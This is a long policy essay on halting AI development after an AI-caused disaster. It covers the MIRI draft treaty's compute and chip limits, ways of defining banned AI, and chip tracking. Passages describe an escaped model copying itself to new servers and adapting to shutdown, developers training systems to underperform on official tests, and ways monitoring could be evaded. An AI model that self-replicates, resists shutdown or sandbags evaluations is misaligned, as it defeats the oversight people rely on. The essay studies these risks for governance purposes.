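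Agreeing about the danger might not be enough either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which a warning shot changes very little. A simplified version shows why. Let *V* be the prize for winning the race and *D* the cost of a disaster, which falls on everyone whoever causes it. A state thinks that its own AI would cause a disaster with probability *p* and that its rival's would do so with probability *q*. Going first is then better than going second by

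*V* + (*q* − *p*)*D*.

If the state considers both systems equally dangerous, *D* drops out, and a higher estimate of the damage has no effect on the race. If it trusts its own engineers more, with *p* at 10% and *q* at 20%, a larger *D* gives it a stronger reason to hurry. Both rivals can trust their own engineers more at the same time.

This argument holds only if we ignore a third possibility, that neither side builds the system. If each side can verify that the other has stopped, nobody runs the risk, and a larger *D* does favour stopping. The paper allows that a severe enough disaster could change the race by prompting regulators to alter what the players stand to gain or lose, for example through liability. So fear helps advocates of a ban only if they can offer a halt that each side can verify.

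Agreeing on a ban is harder if the disaster left one rival better off than another. If one country lost half its data centres and another lost none, the second would gladly accept a freeze, but the first would see it as a permanent defeat. The Soviet Union viewed the Baruch Plan in much the same way. Open war would make agreement harder still, because each side might hope to win with more advanced AI.

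### Which losses are permanent

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that became convinced of the danger would still be able to stop AI development. He works at MIRI, like several of the people who worked on the draft treaty, and uses that treaty's controls on chips, training and research as his model of what governments would need to do. He lists fifteen ways they could lose the ability to impose such controls, sorts them into four groups, and rates how reversible each one is.

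| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including models that gain ability by running longer | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | |
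| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Public dependence on AI; power shifting to more countries | Company lobbying; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible. A catastrophe could do most to repair the political losses in the last column. Frightened leaders may admit inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the START nuclear treaties despite deep mistrust, and companies will find it harder to lobby. But fear can't erase what researchers know or recall files that have already spread.

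Governments may have less time to act than they would if algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Barnett gives estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If research continued unchecked at the high rate, the number of chips needed to train a given model would fall from 10,000 to one in a little over two years, instead of about nine. The high figure may well be wrong, but a government that took five years to negotiate limits on chips would be relying on its being wrong.

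One loss can also lead to others. Developing a dangerous model can lead directly to its release. If the model can do AI research, it also weakens any restriction on human researchers, because its owner no longer needs those researchers. By the time a society acts after a disaster, someone has probably already developed a dangerous model, and the most urgent task is to find out whether it has also been released.

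### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

The obvious response is to delete the model. Deleting one copy is easy, but according to Barnett, no one has solved the problem of showing a suspicious rival that no copy survives.

Surveillance that begins after the disaster can't show whether copies of the weights left the developer's premises earlier. Ordinary training creates many copies, because developers run numerous instances of the weights on different chips and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, throughout. The weights of a leading openly available model take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Even a tamper-proof log of every file transfer could miss a copy, since someone could reconstruct weights from a chip's physical behaviour, for example by measuring the power it draws. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

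A government that had destroyed every copy would therefore look just like one that had kept a copy in a safe, and its rivals would have to plan for the possibility that it had kept one. They would also have little historical reason to trust in secrecy. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos.

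Even one surviving copy of a leading model matters, because Barnett estimates that training one takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about thirteen H100s, plus some more for the calculations, so the hardware might cost roughly half a million dollars. To stop people from running the model, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters and detect forbidden work on them, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

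The situation would be worse if the model could survive without human help by obtaining computing power, copying itself to new servers and adapting to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme measures such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

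### Three starting points

A government's options will depend on whether the dangerous model has escaped and whether anyone can still make advanced chips. The table compares three simplified situations, though a real disaster could combine the last two.

| Situation | Easier | Harder | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry intact, model contained | Halting large training runs; keeping older, safer AI in use | Holding public support once the emergency passes | Proof that no hidden copy exists |
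| Chip industry intact, weights copied elsewhere | Persuading people that the danger continues | Monitoring small clusters as well as large ones | Recalling every copy; relying on training limits alone |
| Chip industry destroyed | Preventing large new projects; licensing factories as they reopen | Finding surviving chips when records and inspectors are gone | A quick return to the old supply of chips |

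Containment is technically the best of these situations, but it may be the hardest politically. The companies will still be rich, and they can say the safeguards worked, since the model never got out. Millions of people will still depend on AI at work. A ban that left older systems running would disrupt their work less, and Barnett recommends this where those systems are not dangerous. The government would need to pass its main laws quickly, before people began to see the disaster as a near miss.

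If the model's weights have escaped, a ban on training comes too late to be the main defence. Governments could and should still prevent anyone from building a stronger successor at a large data centre, but they would also have to police use of the stolen model. Police may be able to trace a copy shared among a few people, but they could do almost nothing about thousands of downloads. The danger would then depend on what the model can do. If it can help to build weapons but contributes little to AI research, the danger is grave but roughly fixed, and better defences could reduce it over time. If it can automate AI research, each group that runs it may be using it to develop a more dangerous model.

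If the disaster destroyed the chip industry, enforcers would have time that no law could give them. A handful of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Rebuilding a known process would presumably be quicker, especially if engineers and documents survived. The ban would be hardest to maintain during reconstruction, when every government would want the first factory on its own soil. The loss of new supply would also increase the advantage of any state that still held a few thousand old chips, and that state would have little reason to declare them.

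### The first steps

Governments can do much of the preparation before a disaster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls for them to write and maintain emergency plans for several extreme scenarios, including a loss of control over AI. The order of the steps in such a plan should depend mainly on how soon delaying each one would do permanent harm.

1. *Halt training.* Every further day of a large run may produce a more capable model and more copies of it. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so a government can reach much of it within days. If officials can't tell which programs are safe, they can cut the power and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the machines are off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it also ends useful AI services, but for a few weeks it has the great merit of needing no new technology.

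2. *Secure the weights.* Investigators would disconnect the storage that holds the dangerous model and its checkpoints, restrict who can enter, and watch the developer's networks and staff for attempts to remove a copy. This should begin on the same day as the halt. It comes second only because a model in training is still changing and a stored one is not.

3. *Count the chips.* Owners will start to move or hide hardware as soon as they expect confiscation, and some states may stockpile it. A freeze on sales and transfers can take effect at once. The full count, which the lasting controls on hardware will need, could take months or years.

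4. *Preserve evidence of the cause.* This has to run alongside the other steps from the first hour. Cutting the power erases whatever is in a chip's working memory, so technicians should save logs and the state of running programs first if they can do so without leaving a dangerous system in operation. The developer may face ruinous lawsuits and should not have sole custody of the records.

Preserving the evidence is risky because the most important exhibit is the model itself. Investigators may have to run it in tests to learn whether it acted on its own, but an archive that kept it for them would also attract thieves. One compromise is for rival states to jointly control a single sealed copy, keep it offline for a fixed period, and then destroy it in front of witnesses. This wouldn't prove that no other copy existed, but it would let several governments examine the same evidence before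 they argued about what it meant.

Too much secrecy could undermine an investigation into the disaster. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, restricted atomic information so tightly that American war planners did not know the size of their country's arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 plan that called for 196 bombs, when the country had about seven at the end of that year. Investigators of an AI disaster would have good reasons to withhold instructions that could help someone rebuild the system, but they would have to share enough about the cause to convince people who suspect a cover-up.

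Rivals would also need a better sequence than the Baruch Plan's, which had one side reveal its resources first. Each could shut down a matching share of its large data centres on the same day, admit the other's inspectors, and then move on to the next share. A side that pulled out halfway would have learned about as much as it had revealed. Equal shares would still be hard to define if the disaster had hit one country much harder, and neither side would know what the other had hidden. But the shutdowns could start within weeks, while both governments were still frightened, and negotiators could work on the permanent treaty with the data centres already off.

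## Defining what is forbidden

Once the large data centres are shut down, governments have to define what remains forbidden. Developers should be able to tell in advance whether a project is legal, inspectors need something they can check, and people born centuries later should still understand the rule. It is hard to write a definition that meets all three requirements. The commandment in *Dune* forbids what people fear, a machine in the likeness of a human mind, but people can disagree about what counts as one. The law in *Erewhon* bans types of machine that have been in use for less than 271 years. Anyone can apply that cutoff, but a machine's age has little to do with its danger.

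Lawmakers today could define the offence by what a system can do, what its makers are doing, what they intend, how much computation they use for training, or how many chips they own.

### Capability

The most direct law would forbid building AGI, but researchers disagree about what AGI is. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects published definitions of AGI and related terms. One requires only the intelligence of an average person, while another implies that the machine could automate most paid work. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) surveys the field and defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences, citing the many people who can't work out 13 × 17, and so rejects the comparison with people.

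Suppose a system does most paid work as well as a typical employee but can't learn a job missing from its training data. It would be illegal under the paid-work definition and legal under the scientist one. Companies would fight hard over such a case. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025), a longer version of Aguirre's essay, mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI, for their contract, as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion.

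A capability test also comes late, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence by capability, as AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues use the definition to state the treaty's purpose and put the enforceable rules elsewhere.

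### Activity and intent

A law could instead forbid the use of AI to improve AI, the activity that makes the danger grow. Aguirre suggests forbidding systems that can improve themselves autonomously, that replicate and evolve, or that are designed to escape confinement. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on the legal status of AI, has a similar list: unrestricted self-learning, self-replication and the independent formation of goals. It also warns that a prohibition alone may drive the work underground or offshore.

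Programmers already use AI to write software, including software that trains other AI. An engineer who asks a coding assistant to fix an error in a training program is using AI to improve AI. A company whose system finds a faster way to multiply matrices for weather forecasts is doing the same, since neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. Adding words such as "autonomously" and "unrestricted" to the ban would exempt both. But a developer with a fully automatic research system could then employ one person to approve each change and claim that a human was in charge.

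Legislators could also define the offence by its purpose, forbidding research meant to produce machines more generally capable than people. Criminal courts routinely judge intent, for example when deciding whether a killing is murder. Even if determined researchers could evade such a law, it would discourage many others, because most want to publish their work and keep a respectable job. The law would be hard to apply to a team that builds an AI scientist and says it wants only a tool that thinks and never acts, because the team may be sincere and still produce an AGI.

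An international protocol on blinding lasers has the same weakness. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and Scher and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't forbid making one by accident. They want their treaty to cover accidents because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Their draft would therefore presume that anyone who develops AI beyond its training limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence, so a prosecutor would only have to prove the size of the run. This is hard on a developer who miscounted, but a national law could let defendants challenge the presumption to reduce their sentence while keeping the oversized run itself an offence.

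### The limits in the MIRI draft

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |
| Training from 10²² FLOP up to those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
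| 16 H100-equivalents or fewer | May stay outside monitored facilities |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while FLOP are relatively easy to define and count. Police enforcing drink-driving laws similarly measure alcohol, although the danger is impaired judgement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent from arms control. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which avoided arguments about which bombs were too big.

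Under the chip limit, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could easily reach the lower training limit but would find the upper one impractical. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the lower limit, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the upper one. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper limit in under three hours, so the draft puts inspectors there. A chip limit below 16 would reduce the computing power available to cheats, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than a hundred chips to be hard to find already.

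Developers had already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be, and because better methods will make runs of a given size more powerful. Developers have published the weights of many of the older models, so the draft doesn't try to stop people from using them and forbids only large modifications.

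Anyone planning a run in the monitored range would report the code, the data and the expected FLOP beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods from an approved list.

People could still run existing models, including versions of ChatGPT that predate the treaty, wherever monitors could confirm what the chips were doing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. The treaty's technical body could also exempt things like self-driving cars and medical technology, and could let them exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

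Some cases near these limits look odd. A biology laboratory with two eight-chip servers would comply, but a third server in the same building would put it over the limit, even if the laboratory studied only proteins. A developer could train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The draft counts the computation that adjusts a model's own weights, so the small model might stay under the limit although much of its ability came from a far bigger run. Inspectors could still object to the data, but only if the small model's training run exceeded 10²² FLOP.

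After a disaster, the permission to run old models would need an exception for the one that caused it. The law could list banned models by name, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships its members had to scrap. A digital fingerprint can identify a file exactly, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the law would also have to cover modified copies. Courts would then have to decide how much modification makes a different model.

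### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre thinks "human level" is a poor test because people differ enormously and machines' abilities are uneven. He defines AGI by a combination of three properties. Autonomy means carrying out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the system was not specifically trained for. Intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best.

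A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. Under his scheme, a developer would have to register a system before training it if the system was strong in two of these three properties: autonomy, generality and expertise. A system strong in all three would need the government's prior approval for its safety plan, and its makers would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. He expects most companies would choose not to build one. He would ban systems outright only above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second of running speed, until states agreed to lift those caps.

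Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. The data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about four months to reach it. Aguirre concedes that a cap on computation is crude and unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. He relies on it mainly to block superintelligence and leaves AGI to liability and licensing. That approach would be too permissive after a disaster, but legislators could keep his test and prohibit any system that met it.

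He does cover two things that the MIRI limits miss, running speed and distillation. Some models give better answers when they compute for longer, which a limit on training doesn't prevent, so he also caps running speed. He estimates that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second is enough to match the speed at which people process text, so his cap would still allow at least 10,000 times as much. He accounts for distillation by adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total.

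An expert, general model that only answers questions is a borderline case of the combination. A short program could feed its answers back to it as instructions and give it access to other software, and the model would start to act. Aguirre therefore counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so, though lawyers would argue about what "easily" means. He also admits that strongly increasing one of the properties tends to increase the others.

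### Whether anyone can recognise a forbidden system

A more basic objection is that no inspector could recognise a dangerous system, even in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this claim on the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

1. Suppose that someone has a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people.
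2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, isolated from the outside world so that it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops. Since *T* could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there can be no perfect checker.

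Alfonseca and colleagues extend the point to intelligence with Rice's theorem, a related result that covers any behavioural property some programs have and others lack. They conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. It may still be possible to judge a particular program. A regulator doesn't need a method that works on everything, because it can approve the programs it can show to be safe and refuse the rest, including harmless ones it can't judge. Refusing every program would keep out all the dangerous ones, so the difficulty is approving enough useful programs for people to tolerate the rule.

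Rice's theorem is also limited to what a program computes, so it doesn't prevent an inspector from finding out how many FLOP went into a training run or how many chips are in a building.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that this can't help with superintelligence, because a machine able to tackle epidemics or poverty would need an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone could safely contain a useful superintelligence, but it doesn't count against a ban, since a society that has given up superintelligence can manage with restricted programs.

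Aguirre says proofs currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. A regulator who demanded a proof of safety would therefore have to refuse nearly every large neural network, including ones that people use at work. The MIRI draft is a looser version of the same policy. It would ban large training runs and unfamiliar methods but allow smaller models that nobody has proved safe.

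### How each definition could fail

Every definition can be evaded, but large-scale evasion should leave traces. The signs below are suggestions, and none would be proof by itself.

| Offence defined by | Likely failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers train a system to do badly on the official test | It does better at work than under examination |
| Activity | A person rubber-stamps an automatic research loop | Results arrive faster than the staff could produce them |
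| Intent | Developers give the work an innocent name | Former AGI researchers gather in one unregulated field |
| Training size | Smaller runs reach the forbidden ability | Test scores rise among models of equal FLOP |
| Number of chips | Owners split a large cluster between sites | Many sites hold just under the limit |

Algorithmic progress makes the limit on training size the one most certain to weaken. Scher and colleagues plan for this by having the technical body test models from the monitored range and revise the limits if the results are worrying. The body would also monitor old models, since a new way of writing instructions can make a model perform much better without further training. But developers don't have to report runs below 10²² FLOP, so the body would also need to find and test some models trained below that threshold, because a breakthrough might appear there first.

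The ban may also cover harmless work. Scher and colleagues took their definition of AI from a US senator's bill to protect whistleblowers, and they concede that it may be too broad and should not apply to tools like spellcheckers. A growing list of exemptions would be a sign that the rule was too broad. It would also make it easier for a general system to pass as an exempt one. For example, a medical model that reads research, talks to patients and plans their treatment for months already does much of what an AGI would do. To find such cases, officials could test exempt systems on tasks outside their field, where a narrow system should do badly.

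A new kind of AI could escape limits on training compute. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for other routes to superintelligence, such as imitating the brain or writing out the rules of reasoning by hand. A program of hand-written rules involves no training, so it would count as zero FLOP, and it might not need AI chips. The draft's general prohibition on superintelligence would still apply, but inspectors would have no training compute to count and would have to judge the program's capability. The clearest warning would be a system that did well on broad tests with no reported training.

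### Who may change the wording

Every limit will need revision, so whoever can revise the limits controls the ban. In the MIRI draft, a Director-General heads the technical body and proposes changes, while an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, oversees the work. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and every council member has a veto. The council can also amend the treaty unanimously, while other countries may only make recommendations. Aguirre proposes that an international agency agree on the caps with the countries that sign. The agency could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could offer something like a proof of safety.

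Scher and colleagues think requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also lets any one government block a stricter limit. As AI methods improve, a fixed limit allows more capable systems, so a government that wanted a weaker ban would only have to veto every change.

The emergency power should be restricted too, because the draft doesn't say that it may only be used to tighten the rules. If it were used to loosen them for thirty days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 260 times the limit, and no later vote could undo what they had produced. A mistaken tightening would mean a month of lost work. It would be safer to let the Director-General act alone to lower a limit, to keep it lowered until the council voted to restore it, and to make any increase slow. But an overcautious official could then hold up useful medical work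 for years with the support of a single council member.

Over centuries, small decisions will matter more than formal amendments. A Director-General can serve at most eight years, so a ban lasting 300 years would need at least 38 Directors-General, each free to interpret the rules a little differently. The easiest way to weaken the ban is through exemptions, which the Director-General can grant by judging an activity safe, provided no council member objects. Enough exemptions could make the ban ineffective even if the official limit stayed at 10²⁴.

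Later officials may also forget what the numbers were for. The unit should remain usable, since the draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second, which people can measure even when no H100s are left. But the limit of 10²⁴ reflects what the algorithms of 2025 could do. Officials who inherited only the number might keep it after it had stopped protecting anyone, or drop it because they saw no reason for it. The treaty could guard against both mistakes by recording, next to each limit, the ability it is meant to prevent and the test results that would show the limit had failed.

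## Controlling AI chips and their manufacture

Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP requires knowing where the AI chips are and what they are computing. Under the MIRI draft, governments would find existing chips, move them to monitored sites, track new ones from the factory onwards, and check what all of them are computing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines much the same procedure for governments that act only after AI has done substantial harm, and includes preliminary grades of how ready each measure is.

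### Why control is feasible now

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three factories run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. To print circuits, those factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two or three companies make most of this memory. The industry is becoming less concentrated as China develops its own supply chain, but inspectors could still cover nearly all of it.

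Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These estimates come from company accounts, customs records and press reports, and they date quickly because the capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

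Finding almost all the chips might not be enough. If inspectors found 99% of those 20 million, 200,000 would be missing. In a single data centre, the missing chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half.

### Finding the chips

The draft's appendix on locating chips starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and the most dangerous to miss.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring clusters this large |
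|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the training times only for the smallest cluster in each group. A cluster of 9,000 chips could stay unmonitored until day 10 and perform more than seven times the permitted FLOP by then. That is still far less than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, so this gap in monitoring is tolerable if a dangerous system needs a run of that size.

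The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. An honest government that needed the appendix's two years would be in breach for most of that time, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it was slow or cheating. The treaty would be better if it included the longer deadline for small clusters.

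Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with the sales records of chip makers, distributors and server companies. Power use would also help officials find large sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 14 megawatts, which requires conspicuous electrical equipment. Sixteen H100s would need about 22 kilowatts, which many small businesses could supply without attracting notice. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy to find and are unsure about clusters of 1,000.

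For small clusters, officials would rely more on payments and police work. Governments could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them to a monitored site. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them in secret. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch people trading chips outside the system. These methods assume that the government wants to find the chips on its territory. Other methods are needed for a government that hides its own chips.

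### What smuggling shows about the count

Officials can use sales records to trace chips only as far as the last buyer who kept honest records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China in breach of American export controls. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

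Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. In the largest case, American prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The two results roughly agree, but both depend on guesses, such as the assumption that anywhere from 10% to 80% of diversion had become public.

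A treaty should reduce smuggling by giving China a reason to stop it, since selling these chips inside China is now legal. But the treaty would not recover the chips that smugglers have already delivered. Reporters found dealers who sold a few dozen or a few hundred at a time, so many of the chips may be in clusters too small to find from their power use. Even if China registered every chip, American officials would have no complete records to check its count against.

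### Moving them to monitored sites

Most large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners, once inspectors had installed cameras and tamper-proof equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger shared sites. Their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Each government would give the treaty's technical body a register of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Moving a chip would require approval and 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not report a chip as scrap and then sell it.

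Scher and colleagues argue that chips are easier for other states to watch, and if necessary disable, when they are in a few places. But this also makes them easier for a host government to seize. The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have spread its plants among several countries to guard against seizure, whereas the MIRI draft would leave most of the chips in the United States. Other countries might accept that in an emergency, but if the ban is meant to last centuries, they would have good reason to ask that some replacement chips go elsewhere.

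### Tracking new chips

Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication to its installation in a registered data centre. They would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory and the plants that test, package and assemble the parts. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking would barely affect other products, because an AI chip is easy to tell from a phone chip by its large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

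The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh every vehicle large enough to hold a missile, and sometimes x-ray it. Chips are harder to monitor because a suitcase can hold several, so inspectors would have to count them on the production line as well as at the gate.

Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, but each sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. The equipment rule is stricter because a factory can supply chips for decades, while a chip is useful for a few years. Without it, a country could join the treaty, build a chip industry with imported equipment, and then leave. The council could also cap the world's annual chip production to prevent anyone from building up a reserve.

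### Checking what the chips do

Operators of a monitored data centre would declare its workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. Inspectors would also measure power, heat and network traffic. A simple restriction would be to connect the chips with slow cables, which would permit inference but make large training runs impractical, because chips have to exchange far more data during training with the methods of 2025. A new training method that needed less communication would weaken this restriction.

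It is much harder to check that a permitted model isn't doing something dangerous, such as AI research. Scher and colleagues thought the models that existed in August 2025 weren't capable enough to make this urgent. It probably would be urgent after a disaster caused by AI, especially if copies of the model that caused it had survived. When inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off.

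Military and intelligence agencies will object to foreign inspectors in their data centres. The draft would let these sites rely more on automatic measurements and less on visits. This makes the treaty easier to sign but weakens the evidence about the sites a suspicious rival cares about most.

Chips could eventually do some of the monitoring. An on-chip mechanism might report the chip's location, restrict it to approved work, or stop it unless an authority regularly renewed its permission. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated on-chip location tracking and on-chip monitoring "low" in readiness, their grade for measures without a working prototype. They rated periodic inspections, shipment tracking and the verified closure of factories "high", meaning that no technical obstacle remained. A year later, in *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes early work on these mechanisms but says they must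 still advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and be able to withstand attacks by states.

A ban starting in 2026 would therefore depend on people at the site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms secure enough to use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the following year. They hope engineers could then retrofit existing chips within another year or two.

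### Keeping the chips or dismantling them

Inspectors can detect a violation, but they can't stop a government that expels them. Other countries would then have only the breakout time to respond, which is how long the violator needs to build the forbidden system. The table gives only the training time, for two assumed sizes of dangerous training run. These times are for chips working as one efficient cluster and exclude preparation and failed attempts, so a real breakout would take longer.

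| H100-equivalents available | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Run of 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 day | 12 days |
| 1 million | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 32 years |

If AI chips and the industry that makes them no longer existed, a violator would have to rebuild the industry before training anything. Scher and colleagues think this might take a decade or more. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same estimate, even for technologically advanced countries. Other states would have years to notice and respond.

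Dismantling would be very expensive. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, so 20 million H100-equivalents would come to $600 billion. That estimate is too high for the chips themselves, because newer ones provide the same computing power for less, but it leaves out the buildings and the value of everything people use AI for. Losing the factories would add to the expense. TSMC makes phone chips with some of the same processes, so a government that closed only the AI production lines would keep most of the machines and skilled staff needed to reopen them. To get a breakout time of a decade, the world would have to give up much of its advanced chip industry, including the parts that supply phones and ordinary computers.

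Barnett and colleagues describe a cheaper measure, a moratorium on making new AI chips. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. Rival states could easily verify it with satellites and electricity data. But it works best before anyone has made the chips that a dangerous system needs. After a disaster caused by such a system, those chips would already exist, so governments would also have to control or destroy them.

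Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips running so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI. They think countries are more likely to agree to a treaty that allows this. Such a treaty also gives countries a reason to join, because only members could own AI chips. They are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the treaty would stop a violator in time, and they doubt that a longer breakout time clearly justifies shutting everything off.

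These are good reasons for a halt of a few decades, which is what the draft is for. The argument about enforcement is much weaker for a ban lasting centuries. A breakout time of twelve days is safe only if other governments are able and willing to act within that time in every year of the ban. A disputed election, a civil war or an epidemic could paralyse them for longer. With a breakout time of ten years, a paralysed government could recover, or its successor could act instead.

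The political argument holds for longer, because people would feel the losses from dismantling every year and might repeal the ban. Suppose that a monitored ban has a 0.2% chance each year of ending through a breakout and a 0.1% chance of ending through repeal, while dismantling cuts the breakout risk to 0.02% but raises the repeal risk to 0.4%. The monitored ban would then have a 41% chance of lasting 300 years, and the dismantled one 28%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a higher risk of repeal can outweigh the benefit of a longer breakout time.

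Governments could also combine the two approaches by closing the factories and letting the existing chips wear out under inspection. If 15% of the remaining chips failed each year, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 4 million after ten years and 150,000 after thirty. Hospitals and businesses would have time to adapt, and the breakout time would lengthen as the stock shrank. The world would still lose the factories, and the early years would be as dangerous as under the MIRI plan.

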